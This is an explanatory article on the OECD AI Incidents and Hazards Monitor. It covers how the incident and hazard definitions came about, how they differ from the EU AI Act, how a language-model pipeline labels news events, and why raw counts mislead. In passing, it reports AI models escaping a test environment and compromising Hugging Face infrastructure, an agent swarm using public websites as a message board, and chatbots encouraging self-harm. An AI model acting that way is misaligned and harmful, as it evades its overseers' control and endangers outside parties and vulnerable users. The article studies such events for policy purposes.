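# The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and its definitions of AI incidents and hazards

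## What the monitor is and where its definitions came from

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public database of news reports about harm and possible harm from artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs it on its AI policy website, OECD.AI. Software scans the world's news every day, picks out stories about AI systems that hurt people or might do so, and labels each event as an AI incident or an AI hazard. An incident is an event in which AI led to harm, while a hazard is an event or circumstance in which AI could plausibly lead to harm. Both definitions come from a short paper the OECD published in May 2024.

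At the end of November 2026, visitors to the front page of the OECD's *AIM* could search about 19,400 entries. Filters include date, country, industry, type of harm, group affected, and how much autonomy the AI system had. Charts show the number of events and articles over time. A typical entry has a title, a date, a country, a summary of a few sentences, some tags, and a paragraph explaining the choice of label. A language model writes the summary and the explanation.

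That week, for example, AIM recorded the use of AI smart glasses and earpieces to cheat in language exams in South Korea as an incident. It recorded as a hazard a warning from Mark Branson, president of the German financial regulator BaFin, although no attack had happened. Branson said that a large cyberattack on Germany's financial firms was imminent and that advances in AI were adding to the danger.

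No company is legally required to report to AIM, and no government is legally required to adopt the OECD's definitions. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) leaves each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards to address and to decide what counts as serious. The OECD asks readers not to present the monitor's contents as its official views or those of its member countries, and it warns in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that it does not independently verify the news reports. Anyone with a legal duty to report has to refer to the law that imposes it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has its own definition of a "serious incident".

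### Harm, risk, hazard and near miss

In the basic vocabulary, a hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a car's worn brakes. If the car rolls through a red light while nobody is crossing, that is a near miss. If it hits a cyclist and breaks their leg, the broken leg is the harm.

Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A driver lowers the risk by leaving the car in the garage most days and raises it by driving past a school every morning. A very improbable event can still carry a high risk if enough people would die in it. Perset and Aranda call risk a function of probability and severity but give no formula; the simplest choice is to multiply them.

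The OECD also defined an AI system in its 2019 Recommendation on AI, and revised the definition in 2024. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a piece of text, a recommendation or a decision, which can affect the physical world or a virtual one. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

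This definition is broad, but people noticed early that systems outside it can also cause harm. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) reports a concern raised at the OECD's workshops about smart contracts, programs that can make substantial cryptocurrency trades on their own. They need not use any recognised AI technique, yet they can do much the same damage as a system that does.

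### From the 2022 workshops to the 2024 definitions

An OECD expert group on classification and risk began working on AI incidents in 2020. In March 2022, the OECD took the idea of a "Global AI Incident Tracker" to a meeting in Singapore with companies including Google, Microsoft, the ride-hailing firm Grab and several banks. In July and August, it held two informal workshops on a trial definition. The European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate catalogue that relies on submissions and human editors, took part.

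Participants disagreed about whether violations of rights should count as harm. Many wanted to include privacy violations and discrimination alongside injury and financial loss, but others cautioned that tangible harm is hard to demonstrate in such cases. They also expected it to be hard to prove that an AI system had caused a given harm. They feared that a legal duty to report would make companies less forthcoming, especially about near misses, and expected most reports to come from the people harmed.

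Near misses were originally a separate tier in the workshops, defined as events in which an AI system almost caused harm and only circumstance, rather than any safety measure, prevented it. Perset and colleagues illustrate the tiers with self-driving cars. Cars on sale with known defects are a hazard, a car that fails to stop at an intersection without hurting anyone is a near miss, and if it does hurt someone the event is an incident. The experts later dropped the middle tier because they saw no objective way to tell when an event had come close enough to harm. They moved near misses into the hazard category, which now covers both the car that failed to stop and the defective car that is still unsold.

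In November 2022 the OECD's staff presented a concept note to the Working Party on AI Governance, a group of national delegates. The note proposed a common way of reporting AI incidents and provisionally defined an incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm to people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. This definition did not yet mention critical infrastructure or include harm that had not happened.

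The OECD formalised its Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023 and tasked it with developing a common reporting framework and the monitor. The framework is meant to ensure that a report filed in one country makes sense in another. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the monitor as a "reality check" on whether the definitions and the framework work in practice.

Four people chaired the group:

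- Irina Orssich of the European Commission
- Elham Tabassi of NIST
- Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia
- Mark Latonero, then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

Its contributors included government officials from Germany, Türkiye, Brazil and the United Kingdom, staff of IBM, GitHub and IKEA, and people from research and advocacy bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the AIID, also took part. Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of the OECD's staff wrote the definitions paper.

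Before settling on its definitions, the OECD reviewed those used in other fields. Its October 2023 stocktaking drew on more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Nearly all of them base their definitions on harm, but they disagree on whether an event must cause harm to count as an "incident".

| Field | What "incident" means there |
|---|---|
| Civil aviation (US and EU rules) | An occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect safety |
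| Nuclear and radiological events | An event at level 3 or below on a seven-level scale; anything worse is an accident |
| Business continuity (ISO 22301) | An event that is, or could lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| Medical devices (EU) | Among other things, any malfunction of a device on the market |
| AI (OECD, 2024) | An event that has led to harm |

Readers who know aviation terms could easily misread AIM because the OECD uses "serious incident" differently. Under the EU's aviation rules, a serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable. The OECD would call such an event a hazard if nobody was harmed. Its definition of a serious AI incident requires harm that has already happened, such as a death.

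The EU narrowed its definition of a serious AI incident while the OECD was working on its own definitions. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included events that "might have led or might lead" to grave harm. The text the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 no longer contained that phrase and covered only events that lead to harm. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the definitions paper the next day. Perset and Aranda modelled their definition of a serious incident on the EU's and defined potential harm separately.

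The stocktaking found many definitions of "hazard" in general safety standards, where the word usually means a potential source of harm, but none specific to AI. Perset and colleagues suggested that such a source might be poor training data that could later produce a biased system, or a system that draws conclusions without human review. Both are ongoing conditions, which the 2024 definition can include because it covers a "circumstance" as well as an event.

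In the stocktaking, Perset and Aranda also left the problem of how to define severity for further discussion, and nobody has solved it since. A word like "serious" is vague without numbers, but any numerical threshold is arbitrary, and a sum in dollars means different things in different countries.

The expert group discussed the definitions at six meetings between March 2023 and February 2024, and the OECD published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) on 6 May 2024. The paper's headings call each one a "draft definition", but they have been the working text since then for both AIM and the group's other task, a common reporting framework. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds on the definitions and reduces 88 possible reporting criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. The framework is meant to complement national reporting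 rules, not replace them.

### The launch of AIM and its state in December 2026

The OECD released AIM before it published the monitor's definitions. Staff were already tracking incidents by June 2023, according to *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023), a press release from Muller's own organisation, ALLAI. The beta version followed in late October or early November. The OECD's launch post says the stocktaking paper came out "this week", and that paper is dated 27 October (OECD, 2023). Digital Watch's *OECD releases AI Incidents Monitor to address AI challenges with evidence-based policies* links the release to the G7's recent agreement on a code of conduct for AI developers, which G7 leaders announced on 30 October.

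The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds public-interest uses of data and AI, supports the monitor's development. It is unclear how much of its money goes to the monitor. The foundation's *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI* lists $250,000 for OECD.AI, but that grant is for global AI policy and indicators work in general.

According to the launch post, AIM was meant to give policymakers real-time evidence about which risks were real and which kinds of AI system caused them. It would also inform the common reporting framework and eventually grow into a worldwide pool of standardised reports. The OECD argued that a central repository for all incidents was necessary, whether countries made reporting voluntary or mandatory.

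From the start, the monitor was meant partly to warn of future harms. The post raised the question of hazards and "precursor events", which complete part of the path to a much larger harm without causing it. The beta version had a "future threats only" checkbox, so a user could search for robots and see only news about possible future threats. The organisers of a December 2024 conference session, the OECD's *AI Incidents* (2024), also presented the data as a way to identify "early warning signals".

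The "future threats only" checkbox seems to be gone. The search filters that the OECD offered in September 2026 include country, industry, autonomy and language, but not that option. The closest current equivalent is the hazard label, which marks an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, whereas the checkbox was for finding news about the future.

The OECD launched the tool as the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) and still used that name in the reporting framework of March 2025. It had changed the name to the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor by February 2026, when it published *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), a study of AIM's data. The abbreviation stayed the same, and papers from before and after the change refer to the same database.

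Progress on the pool of standardised reports has been slow. In October 2023, Perset and colleagues wrote that the OECD would open AIM to outside submissions in the future, and that they expected court judgments and regulators' decisions to supplement the news. The 2025 framework still described open submissions as a future step, which was expected to help test the 29 criteria and bring the data closer to real-world patterns. As of December 2026, the OECD's methodology page still describes the submission process as under development and lists court rulings and supervisory decisions among the next steps.

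The front page is still labelled "Beta", and its subtitle calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor". That description is more modest than anything in the launch post, and more accurate, because an event can currently enter the database only through a news story. The OECD thinks the incidents reported in the media are probably a small subset of the total, since many others never become public.

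## Deciding whether an event is an incident, a serious incident, a disaster or a hazard

The 2024 definitions paper uses three terms for actual harm (AI incident, serious AI incident and AI disaster) and two for potential harm (AI hazard and serious AI hazard).

An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

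- (a) injury or other harm to people's health
- (b) disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to communities, property or the environment

A serious AI incident involves a more severe form of the same harms, such as a death instead of an injury. If the incident also disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources, it is an AI disaster. Every disaster is therefore also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. Perset and Aranda adapted the wording on disruption and coping from the disaster definitions of the United Nations and the Red Cross.

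A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The definitions have no separate label for a hazard that could lead to a disaster, so a dosing error that could kill one patient and a flaw that could black out a country are both serious hazards.

### Five questions and an invented case

The definitions imply an order of questions:

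1. Did the development, use or malfunction of an AI system play a part? If not, none of the labels apply.
2. Did any of the four harms occur? If so, the event is an incident. If not, skip to question 5.
3. Was the harm grave? If so, it is a serious incident.
4. Did it disrupt a community or society and strain its capacity to cope? If so, it is a disaster.
5. If no harm occurred, could it plausibly have followed, or could it still? If so, the event is a hazard, and a serious one if the harm could be grave.

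Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool underrates sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| What happens | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital starts using the tool, and no patient with sepsis has arrived yet | Serious hazard | The flaw is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to a death |
| The tool ranks a woman with sepsis as low priority, but a nurse notices and moves her up | Serious hazard | Near miss |
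| Nobody notices the next error, and a man waits three extra hours in pain but recovers fully | Incident | Harm to health, but not grave |
| Another patient dies while waiting | Serious incident | Death |
| After an update, the tool underrates most patients across a region, many die, and the hospitals need outside help | Disaster | The region cannot cope with its own resources |

The man's wait is a borderline case. If it had kept him in hospital longer, it would count as serious harm under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains how companies should report incidents under the EU's law. The flaw remains a serious hazard after each injury because it could kill the next patient.

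The trial definition of a near miss used in the OECD's 2022 workshops covered only cases in which luck prevented the harm, so the nurse's catch would not have counted if her check was a safety measure. The 2024 paper dropped the luck requirement.

### Notes that settle harder cases

Perset and Aranda add clarifications to every definition except that of an AI disaster. One clarification is that deliberate misuse counts, even if the AI system worked exactly as its developer intended. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* gives the example of a woman who handed over €830,000 to scammers using deepfakes to pose as Brad Pitt. This is an incident because financial loss counts as harm to property.

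Harm can also occur before anyone uses the system. A developer who trains a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright even if they never release the model.

Other clarifications specify which of the four harms an event belongs under. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and damage to a company's reputation counts as harm to property. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation count as harm to rights if they involve a breach of fundamental rights, so a false story that breaches nobody's rights qualifies only if it causes one of the other harms. Interference with an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere.

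Interactions between AI systems count too, including those between agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that wrote to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September 2026. Under the OECD's definitions, the event is an incident if the unwanted posts harmed the wiki owner's property. Otherwise it is probably a hazard, since agents that misbehave on other people's websites could plausibly damage something more valuable.

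The definitions mention a "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one, but they do not explain how to count such a series. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family.

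Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with AI-related risks that could lead to an incident. A hazard can arise at any stage of a system's life, but it should be more specific than the existence of AI models in general. It may lie in how developers designed or trained a system, or in the setting where people use it.

### The red lights and the dispute over near misses

Incident 8 in the AIID is titled "Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights". Paeth and colleagues explain that the AIID's incidents include alleged "near harm", meaning behaviour that would have caused harm if not for other factors in the environment. Under the OECD's definitions, the same behaviour is a serious hazard, because it hurt nobody but could have killed someone. Breaking traffic law does not make it an incident, because the OECD's rights clause covers only laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual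 property rights.

The AIID also has a category called "issues", for alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Its editors plan to align this category with the OECD's hazards. Unless they also move near misses out of the incident category, the Uber cars case will still count as an incident in the AIID and a hazard under the OECD's wording. Anyone who compares counts of "incidents" from the two databases needs to adjust for this difference.

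The OECD classes near misses as hazards rather than incidents, though people often think it leaves them out altogether. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not incorporate near misses, "similar to" the OECD's. This is correct about the OECD's use of the word "incident".

Sidhu and colleagues find that sources disagree on whether unrealised harm should count as an incident, and they list the question as an open problem. The AIAAIC repository's definition of an incident includes events that could cause harm. Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting starts from the OECD's definition but counts near misses as incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, makes some deceptive behaviour by a model reportable even if it harms nobody.

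The main argument for including near misses is that people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The main objection is that there would be too many reports. The European Commission defends limiting reports to serious incidents by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of information that requires no action.

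Much of this disagreement is about the word "incident", since a government can require reports of hazards without calling them incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven design choices, separate from who reports and whether reporting is mandatory. The word matters, however, when a law attaches a duty only to "incidents" or when someone counts a database's entries.

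### How the EU's "serious incident" differs

The OECD's definition of a serious incident looks much like the AI Act's, but the two differ in the details:

| Element | OECD: serious AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system |
| Health | Death or serious harm to health, of individuals or groups | Death or serious harm to a person's health |
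| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management *and* operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management *or* operation |
| Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws on fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights |
| Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

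The infrastructure clauses differ because the OECD used the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which had "and" where the final law has "or". On a literal reading, an event that stopped a power station's operation but left its management intact would meet only the EU's definition, though the OECD probably did not intend this.

The European Commission's draft guidance limits the AI Act's rights clause to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, although the clause itself omits the word "serious" and so seems broader than the OECD's. According to the OECD's post on deepfake scams, a man in Atlanta spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial recognition match linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. This is an incident under the OECD's definition and arguably a serious one. A single such case in Europe might not meet the Commission's threshold,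 but a system that frequently misidentified people from certain ethnic groups would.

The Commission also treats misuse more narrowly than the OECD does. Its draft covers a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm due to users' unexpected errors. The OECD includes intentional and unintentional misuse, whether or not it was foreseeable.

Even a serious incident is not always reportable under the AI Act. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some uses in hiring and credit scoring. They have 15 days to report after becoming aware of a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. For AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, providers must report only rights infringements under Article 73. If the triage tool is a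 medical device, its maker would report the patient's death under the EU's medical-device rules instead. Those rules also cover malfunctions that might have led to a death, so they could apply to the error the nurse caught.

A separate reporting duty applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Hennis notes that this duty is already in force, while users of the listed high-risk systems do not have to report until 2 December 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis finds that the wiki episode meets none of the Act's four clauses, although no regulator has ruled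 on it. Such an event could still count as an incident or a hazard under the OECD's definitions, which set a lower threshold for incidents and include a separate category for hazards.

### "Indirectly", "plausibly" and "serious"

The OECD does not limit how long the causal chain from an AI system to a harm can be. The European Commission offers a test for its own law, under which an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This test excludes coincidences but not remote causes. If a recommendation algorithm shows someone a hiking video and they break an ankle on the trail a month later, the algorithm may count as a cause under this test, though it would not be sensible to record the injury as an AI incident.

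The Commission's examples are more helpful. In each, a person or organisation acts on an AI system's output and harm follows, as when a doctor relies on a wrong reading of a scan. Someone classifying events could reasonably treat such cases as indirect harm and be more sceptical with each additional step between the output and the harm.

In the OECD's 2025 reporting framework, Perset and colleagues list six ways in which an AI system can be linked to an incident. The system can be the direct cause, a contributing factor, or at fault for failing to act. The indirect links are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. In one example of human error, a self-driving car correctly detects a collision and tries to change lanes, but the driver, who has not seen the danger, stops it. If the car would have stayed in its lane without the system, the AI would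 not count as a cause under the Commission's test, but the event still fits the OECD's list.

"Plausibly" is even looser, because the OECD sets no minimum probability and no time limit. Suppose the triage nurse reviews every ranking and has caught every error for three years. A safety officer could argue that the tool might still plausibly kill someone on a night when the nurse is tired, and the vendor could argue that the nurse's check makes this implausible. Both positions fit the definition. The clarification about AI-related risks does not help, because it includes them "to the extent that such risks could lead to AI incidents", which restates the test. In AIM, a language model makes this judgement from news reports.

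The OECD leaves each jurisdiction to set its own threshold for "serious". This is reasonable because the OECD wants its definitions to work across borders but cannot impose a common law on its members. However, a country's count of serious incidents then depends partly on the threshold it chooses.

The Commission's draft shows that a precise threshold can be arbitrary. Under one of its criteria for serious property damage, the owner can no longer use the property as intended, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Damage of €2 million to a €50 million ship would not meet this criterion because it is 4% of the price, but €60 of damage to a €1,000 drone is 6% and could meet it if the drone no longer flies. The Commission also lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, so the percentage need not be decisive.

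### What to record

The OECD's 2025 framework is a template for reports of both incidents and hazards. It is voluntary: the OECD's policy database lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
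- severity
- type of harm

The other 22 criteria are optional, including the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed or deployed it. A report can therefore be complete under the framework without identifying the AI system, which would make it hard to connect with other reports about the same product. Countries that adopt the framework can make more of the criteria mandatory.

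The options for severity are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". A reporter can select more than one, which is useful when a system has already hurt someone and could cause worse harm. The options for type of harm do not exactly match the four types in the definitions. For example, psychological and physical harm are separate options, although both count as harm to health in the 2024 paper.

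To report the error that the nurse caught, the hospital would select "serious hazard" and, presumably, "physical" for the type of harm, although no physical harm occurred. It could attach the tool's log as supporting material. The framework has no dedicated field for how likely the harm was or what prevented it. The closest is an optional field for actions taken, such as prevention or mitigation, so the hospital would have to explain in the description that the patient was safe only because a nurse disagreed with the ranking.

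## How the monitor selects and labels events, and how to read its counts

The OECD's methodology page doesn't mention a person checking the entries that AIM's software creates. The monitor's counts therefore depend on what journalists cover and how well language models sort that coverage, as well as on how much harm AI does.

### From a day's news to a database entry

The stories come from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into a "news event". Since November 2024, AIM has turned these into entries in five steps:

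1. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The same two models label every article in the event, this time from the article's own text. The event then takes the most common label among its articles.
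4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and tags, including the country, type of harm, severity and groups affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

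To measure how similar two summaries are, the software converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is close to 1 when the summaries describe nearly the same thing.

In the OECD's example of how articles can overturn a label, GPT-4o classifies an event as an incident from its summary, but two of the event's three articles are classified as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. This corrects for misleading summaries, but it makes the label depend on what most journalists chose to focus on. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a man over. One newspaper reports his broken wrist, and two others discuss whether such robots could hurt someone. The event is an incident under the OECD's definition, but AIM might record it as a hazard.

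The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old and adds new articles to an entry for four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage, and warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event. The model writes the summary and tags only when the entry is created. If the man with the broken wrist dies of complications two weeks later, the original entry will still describe an injury, and his death will probably appear as a second event.

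The OECD's methodology page gives no error rate for any of these steps. Even a low rate would matter, because nearly all of the 1,000 daily events are irrelevant. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant events, AIM would gain about ten false entries a day. The OECD reports in one place on the page that the whole pipeline produces only around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that the average is 30, without explaining the difference.

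### The size of the database and the change of method in 2024

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, so hazards made up about 37% of the 14,530 entries. The paper gives no date for the count, but it was probably made between April and June 2026. By the end of November, the total had reached about 19,400, an increase of roughly 20 to 35 entries a day.

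The OECD's figure of 30 a day therefore fits the recent rate better than 10 does. But 30 cannot have been the average since November 2024, because that would have added more than 15,000 entries by the spring of 2026, more than the whole database contained. The figure of 10 may be an older average that nobody has updated.

Before November 2024, AIM used an older kind of machine learning that classified articles from their titles, summaries and first paragraphs. The developers, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, describe this method in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, a Slovene conference paper from October 2024. By the end of August 2024, it had found 12,883 incidents and hazards, dating back to 2014, in 70,612 articles.

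Some of these entries look like mistakes. One was about Apple developing an "AI personality" to replace its voice assistant Siri, which is neither harmful nor obviously hazardous. A search for events in Slovenia returned two results, one of them about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions. Slovenia was relevant only because an article mentioned that Microsoft used more electricity than the whole country.

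Between August 2024 and the count by Mengesha and colleagues, the total grew by only about 1,650. Even ten new entries a day from November 2024 would have added more than 5,000. The OECD most likely removed or merged at least 3,500 of the old entries. It says it is still "retrospectively" annotating old entries with the new method.

Because the method changed, a total published in 2024 is not directly comparable with a current one. The change may also distort the chart on AIM's website. The OECD describes the new annotation as covering incidents and hazards that it had already collected. If so, the annotation can remove old entries that should not have been included, but it cannot add events that the old method missed. The chart would then show too few events before 2024 and make the rise since then look steeper than it was.

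A change of method affects a topic's share of coverage less than its total count, as long as the change affects all topics about equally. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and follows each theme's share of the coverage over time. It finds that some themes take up a growing share, some take up a shrinking share, and some attract attention only intermittently.

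A theme's share of events can shrink even as its number of events grows. If AIM recorded 20 privacy events out of 100 one month and 30 out of 300 a few years later, privacy's share would have fallen from 20% to 10%. The study also measures media attention, so a theme can grow because editors become more interested in it.

### Split incidents and composite stories

Mengesha and colleagues identify two common reasons why an AIM entry may not be a separate incident. The four-day window can split one incident into several entries, because newspapers often return to a story months or years later, when a lawsuit begins or a court rules. AIM also records composite stories, which describe a pattern or a general danger instead of a particular event. A psychologists' association warning about chatbots is one example. Such a story may fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, but it should not count as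 another incident.

They show how much this can matter with a search for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They filtered AIM for American events involving chatbots or content generation that led to death, injury or psychological harm. They then used a language model to pick out the relevant entries, 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

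A similar search of the AIID produced fewer matches but more individual cases: two in 2024 and six in 2025. The two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, but they collect them differently:

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI-related news events from Event Registry | Submissions, mostly news articles, but also legal filings, academic papers and social media posts |
| Selection | Language models | Human editors |
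| Size in the 2026 count | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |
| Common counting problem | One incident under several entries | Several related incidents under one entry |

AIM covers far more news, while the AIID depends on what its contributors read. 123 named people sent in 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. Its editors try to keep separate incidents apart, though they sometimes group closely related ones under one title. The AIID is therefore a better starting point for counting individual cases, and AIM is better for finding events that nobody submitted to the AIID.

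Researchers who combine the databases also risk counting the same failure more than once. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, draws on AIM, the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. It treats its totals as counts of reported incidents rather than distinct failures, because one product can generate many incidents and the databases may record related events separately.

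### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

Even a database without duplicates would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. As a simple formula:

entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × entries per harm

The last term is below one if the press misses most cases and above one if each case produces several entries. A count can double because just one of the three terms doubled.

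Self-driving cars are a good example because US companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The number of reported crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled over the same period, from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 reported crashes per million miles to just under 5.5.

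The distance driven is the weak part of this calculation. The researchers estimated it from an industry association's yearly estimates, milestones announced by the robotaxi company Waymo, and a guess at Waymo's share of the total. But the rate fell unless the cars drove fewer than about 108 million miles in 2025, roughly 40% below the estimate, so the conclusion that it fell is probably right. Most of these crashes damaged property without injuring anyone, so the figures are weak evidence about deaths.

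The estimate for chatbots is much less certain than the one for self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the harm grew but the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third. The researchers assume that OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT also apply to its competitors, some of which offer companion characters popular with teenagers. Their model gives a 59% probability that chatbot use rose while harm per conversation fell, compared with a 91% probability that self-driving car use rose while harm per mile fell.

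Sometimes no estimate is possible. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for AI-enabled cyberattacks that had breached large financial firms and found three matches in one year and four in the next. They classified the trend as unclear because attackers do not disclose how often they try or whether they used AI.

*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk about the monitor, also puts AIM's totals in proportion by comparing the number of incidents with all the AI-related news events that the system detects. The number of incidents is rising, but their share of AI events is stable. News about AI has grown as well, which makes the OECD's statement that existing data show an "exponential increase" in incidents less alarming.

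The amount of AI news is still a poor measure of how much people use AI. A surge of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower incidents as a percentage of AI news without making anyone safer. If millions of people started using a chatbot that the press already covered heavily, AI use would rise but the number of AI stories would change little.

Reporting delays also make trends harder to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the date when harm began with the date recorded for it in AIM, the AIID or the AIAAIC repository. Among incidents with both dates known, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter it was 485 days or more. AIM records the date of the news report, so a peak in its chart may reflect a burst of reporting on older harm.

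*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes corrections for these problems, using data from the AIID. Its model divides incidents by a measure of exposure, estimates how many recent events have yet to be reported, and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. AIM's website does not offer such corrections, so users would have to make their own.

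### What remains after a second screening

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They collected incidents from the three databases and matched 1,901 of them to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In half of these incidents, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

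The researchers used a language model, rather than AIM's own labels, to decide which AIM events to keep. The model read the summary of each event that the other databases did not already cover, and kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part. It dropped hazards, as well as spyware and ordinary computer failures unless the summary said AI was involved. The researchers then looked for similar records up to 45 days apart and had a model decide which of them described the same incident. Later lawsuits and investigations counted as part of the original incident. The model kept records separate in unclear cases, so some duplicates probably remain.

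This left 6,129 incidents from AIM as of September 2026, alongside 2,872 from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository combined. The paper does not report how many AIM entries the model screened, so the rejection rate is unknown. AIM had labelled 9,218 entries as incidents some months earlier, so at most about two-thirds of its incidents remained. The rest were not all errors, because some duplicated incidents in the other two databases and the researchers counted them there instead.

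AIM also found many incidents that the two hand-edited databases lacked. About 68% of the 9,001 incidents in the combined collection came from AIM alone, even after stricter screening and a much longer window for finding duplicates.

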